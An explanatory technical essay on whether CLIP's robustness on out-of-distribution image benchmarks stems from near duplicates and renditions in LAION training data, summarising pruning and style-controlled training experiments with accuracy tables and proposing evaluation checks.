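About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. Of ImageNet's own held-out images, 2.7% have near duplicates in ImageNet's training set and 0.14% in LAION-400M.

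A CLIP model's accuracy on a sketch rises with the cosine similarity between the sketch's embedding and that of its nearest neighbour in LAION. Accuracy is 35% for sketches with a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% for those with a copy in the training data. But these duplicates contribute little to the overall score because they make up only 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch. If the model had classified only 35% of them correctly, its accuracy on the whole test set would have been about one percentage point lower.

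The trend alone does not prove that similar training pictures cause the higher accuracy, because a typical drawing of a common object is both easy to recognise and likely to have lookalikes on the web. To test for causation, the researchers removed 50, 100 or 150 million pictures from a de-duplicated LAION of 200 million and retrained CLIP. Accuracy on the test set fell much faster when they removed the most similar pictures first than when they removed pictures at random. Removing the 100 million least similar pictures barely reduced accuracy.

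In their main experiment, they removed far fewer pictures. For each test picture, they found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. They also added ImageNet to the training data, so each test picture's closest match in the training data was as similar to it as its closest match in ImageNet. They trained CLIP from scratch on each version of the data. The table shows accuracy in percent.

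| Training data | Pairs removed | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.66 | 59.70 | 72.90 | 50.21 | 43.99 | 23.33 |
| Pruned for ImageNet | 377,340 | 68.62 | 59.47 | 72.74 | 49.58 | 45.08 | 23.47 |
| Pruned for V2 | 274,325 | 68.79 | 59.84 | 72.58 | 50.45 | 45.33 | 23.19 |
| Pruned for R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 59.60 | 69.48 | 46.92 | 45.08 | 23.44 |
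| Pruned for Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 59.52 | 69.35 | 44.78 | 44.12 | 22.70 |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75 | 59.37 | 72.82 | 50.14 | 43.73 | 22.70 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 60.05 | 72.44 | 50.25 | 44.43 | 22.99 |
| Pruned for all six | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 58.61 | 67.88 | 44.12 | 44.39 | 22.15 |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that set by 3.4 points. Pruning for the four sets of photographs changed each score by at most 1.4 points. Some of those scores rose, so a difference of about a point is probably noise.

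The line for ImageNet models predicts that a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on data pruned for sketches scored 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that highly similar images do not explain most of CLIP's performance and that other properties of the training data must matter. However, the 14% comes from a single-ID line, so the bias of that measure may account for some of the 30-point gap.

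Pruning also matched LAION to ImageNet only on the distance from each test picture to the nearest training picture. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, 8.9 million LAION pictures still had more than 90% of the similarity needed for removal, compared with 131,000 ImageNet pictures. The model could therefore still learn from millions of pictures that were nearly as close as the ones removed.

### Removing all renditions

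Pruning for a test sketch of a dog removes very similar sketches of dogs, but sketches of cats and chairs remain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explained that they did not remove all sketches because they would have needed a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of a sketch. It is debatable whether that definition should include tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by several of the same researchers, deals with this problem by discarding the doubtful cases. One annotator sorted 19,000 LAION pictures into natural images, renditions and ambiguous pictures, mainly by whether they preserved fine texture. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels and set the confidence thresholds so that 98% of accepted validation pictures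 were correctly classified. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

According to the same classifiers, at least 6.4% of the data left after pruning for all six test sets, or more than 11 million pictures, were renditions. The earlier experiment therefore tested whether CLIP needs close matches to the test pictures, but not whether it needs pictures in the same style.

The new experiment compared CLIP models trained on equal numbers of image-text pairs. One trained only on the 57 million natural images. For two others, the researchers replaced 13 or 16 million of these images with renditions. A fourth trained on a random sample of LAION. The natural test sets include ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, and the rendition test sets include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Because many of the standard test sets mix styles, the researchers also used their classifiers to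 build cleaned versions.

| Training data (57 million pairs) | Natural, standard sets | Renditions, standard sets | Natural, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions included | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions included | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

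A CLIP model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on the cleaned rendition sets as one trained on a random sample, but about as accurate on natural images. The ratio on renditions stayed about the same for training sets between 4 and 57 million pairs. More than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions therefore depends on training on pictures that are not plain photographs. But the 17.8% accuracy without them is far above chance, so a model trained on photographs learns something that transfers to drawings.

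The random sample also contains many ambiguous pictures, such as photographs with large drawn elements, which the natural dataset excludes. These pictures may account for part of the difference. The researchers also did not match the objects shown in the natural images and the renditions. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap of almost 19 points on the standard rendition sets, especially because replacing some natural images with renditions closed the gap.

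### Where the model trained on photographs would fall

These results give a rough estimate of where a model trained only on LAION's photographs would lie relative to the plane. If 10% of a LAION test set consists of renditions, and each model's scores on the photographs and renditions match the averages on the standard sets above, then the model trained on the random sample has a LAION accuracy of 37.9% and the model trained on natural images has 35.4%.

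Suppose also that we use the average accuracy on the natural test sets as ImageNet accuracy, and that the plane weights ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 and LAION accuracy by 0.8 and passes through the point for the random-sample model. The plane then predicts 38.4% accuracy on renditions for the model trained on natural images. Its actual accuracy is 22.0%, so its multi-ID effective robustness would be about −16 points.

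The renditions in the LAION test set explain only about 2 of the 19 points between the two models. The plane can fit Shi and colleagues' data without revealing the other 17 because all their LAION models were trained on random samples with roughly the same share of renditions. The pool needs to include models trained on LAION without its renditions, since removing the renditions from the LAION test set would not solve this problem.

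This evidence suggests that training on renditions produced much of the LAION models' lead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On natural photographs, removing renditions left CLIP's effective robustness unchanged, so the lead there is more consistent with an effect of the ID test set.

### Generalising to a style that was missing from training

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled which styles and objects CLIP trained on. Their base data were mostly photographs with captions. They added pictures from DomainNet, which covers the same classes in several styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They tested every model on sketches of those classes.

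| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and all other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and the other styles recovers over 40% of the gap between the first and last rows, even with no DomainNet sketches in the training data. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raises this to 70%. CLIP can therefore partly combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from sketches of other objects.

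Kempf and colleagues suggest that this ability explains why accuracy fell so little when Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned LAION. The pruned data still contained many sketches, but fewer of those most similar to the test pictures. Kempf and colleagues add that further work must rule out other factors. Their own models were also much smaller than those trained on LAION, and their base datasets had about 0.5 to 10 million samples.

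Adding sketches can also lower accuracy. With sketches of other DomainNet classes, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. This is probably because those classes were also among the possible answers, and the model had learned to associate the sketch style with them.

Some styles are too different from the others for any transfer. In one experiment, a model trained on doodles of some classes scored 50.7% on doodles of those classes but 1.7% on doodles of other classes. Removing style words from the captions did not help. The model used different internal features for doodles than for other pictures.

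A test set can therefore be out-of-distribution to different degrees. The closest training images to a test sketch may be near copies, sketches of other objects, paintings, or only photographs, and the test gets harder with each step in that order. LAION models have many training images of all these kinds, while ImageNet models have very few besides photographs. Calling ImageNet-Sketch out-of-distribution for both groups hides that difference.

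### Test sets chosen against one kind of model

The choice of OOD sets can also introduce bias. Researchers designed the usual sets to differ from ImageNet, and ImageNet-A consists of pictures that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. A model with different weaknesses may do well on all of them. Strong results on these sets show that CLIP handles shifts that ImageNet models handle poorly, but it may do poorly on shifts that no test set covers.

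Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimals in 2024 to test for a weakness in CLIP. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs from the nature-observation app iNaturalist of 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet classes. One part shows the animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and the other shows them in unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models are much less accurate on the second part, which suggested that they rely on the background.

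Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* They separated the objects in each photograph with a segmentation model, replaced everything except the animal with plain grey, and classified the result with CLIP. The gap between the two parts fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, but it should have closed if the background caused the whole difference. They conclude that the photographs with unusual backgrounds may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than the background.

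The experiment probably gives a fair but inexact estimate of the background's share of the gap. It used the correct answer to choose which object to keep, which helps the model, but choosing the object without the correct answer left almost the same gap, 8.8 points. A second method, which marks the animal for a modified CLIP model without deleting the background, reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The model can still use the background in this method, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when the background is removed.

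*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with another method, hiding groups of related pixels and measuring how the model's output changes. It attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. It introduces a dataset, COVAR, that varies these factors for each object, and tests 18 CLIP models on it.

This dispute matters more for the claim that CLIP relies on backgrounds than for effective robustness. If the unusual photographs are harder for every model, a baseline fitted to the two parts includes that difficulty, and only a loss beyond it would count against CLIP. The bias that Shi and colleagues describe can also appear here, because iNaturalist photographs may be closer to one training source than to another.

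*LAION-C* (2025) is a benchmark of pictures with distortions meant to be new even to models trained on web-scale data. This avoids the problem of web data that already contains the test style, but artificial distortions are not natural shifts, and a model that does well on LAION-C may still do badly on unusual viewpoints or species it has rarely seen. Miller and colleagues also found that the linear trend can fail for artificial noise, so researchers need to check the fit before they calculate effective robustness on such a set.

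### Checks to run before trusting a result

The easiest first check is to measure how similar each OOD set is to each training source, which requires no new training, only a search for each test image's nearest neighbours. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are closer to LAION than to ImageNet, and found no significant difference for ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. They measured similarity with CLIP, and a second CLIP model gave similar results, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. An encoder trained differently from CLIP would be a more independent check.

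ObjectNet is the only one of the four OOD sets in the LAION comparison that clearly suits the multi-ID measure. LAION contains many pictures like those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-V2 is hardly out-of-distribution for ImageNet models. But the plane fits the ObjectNet results too loosely to reliably detect differences of a point or two. Shi and colleagues' comparison of YFCC with ImageNet may be less affected, since YFCC consists of Flickr photographs and videos, but someone should measure YFCC's similarity to the OOD sets too.

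Next, we sort the pictures by style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimates that 4% to 10% of ImageNet-R consists of natural images, which makes a test of renditions easier for a model trained on photographs. We can remove the natural images from the OOD set, remove renditions from the web ID test set, and fit the plane again. However, strict cleaning reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 pictures to 15,847 and ImageNet-V2 from 10,000 to 3,604, which makes small differences between models harder to detect.

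The most informative check is to train a few models on photographs from the web source and leave them out of the fit. For the LAION comparison, ResNet-50s trained on 15 million natural images and on the usual smaller subsets would be enough for a first test. If these models lie far below the existing plane on ImageNet-Sketch, as the rough calculation above suggests, refitting the plane with them included would show how much the original plane understated the LAION models' advantage.

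The final check is to compare the models on test sets built against each kind of training data. A claim that web-trained models are more robust is more convincing if they lead on ObjectNet and also do at least as well on CounterAnimals as ImageNet models with equal accuracy on the usual backgrounds. If they lead on one and trail on the other, it is better to report the results separately, with the similarity of each test set to each training source, because an average would depend mostly on how many test sets of each kind the researchers included.
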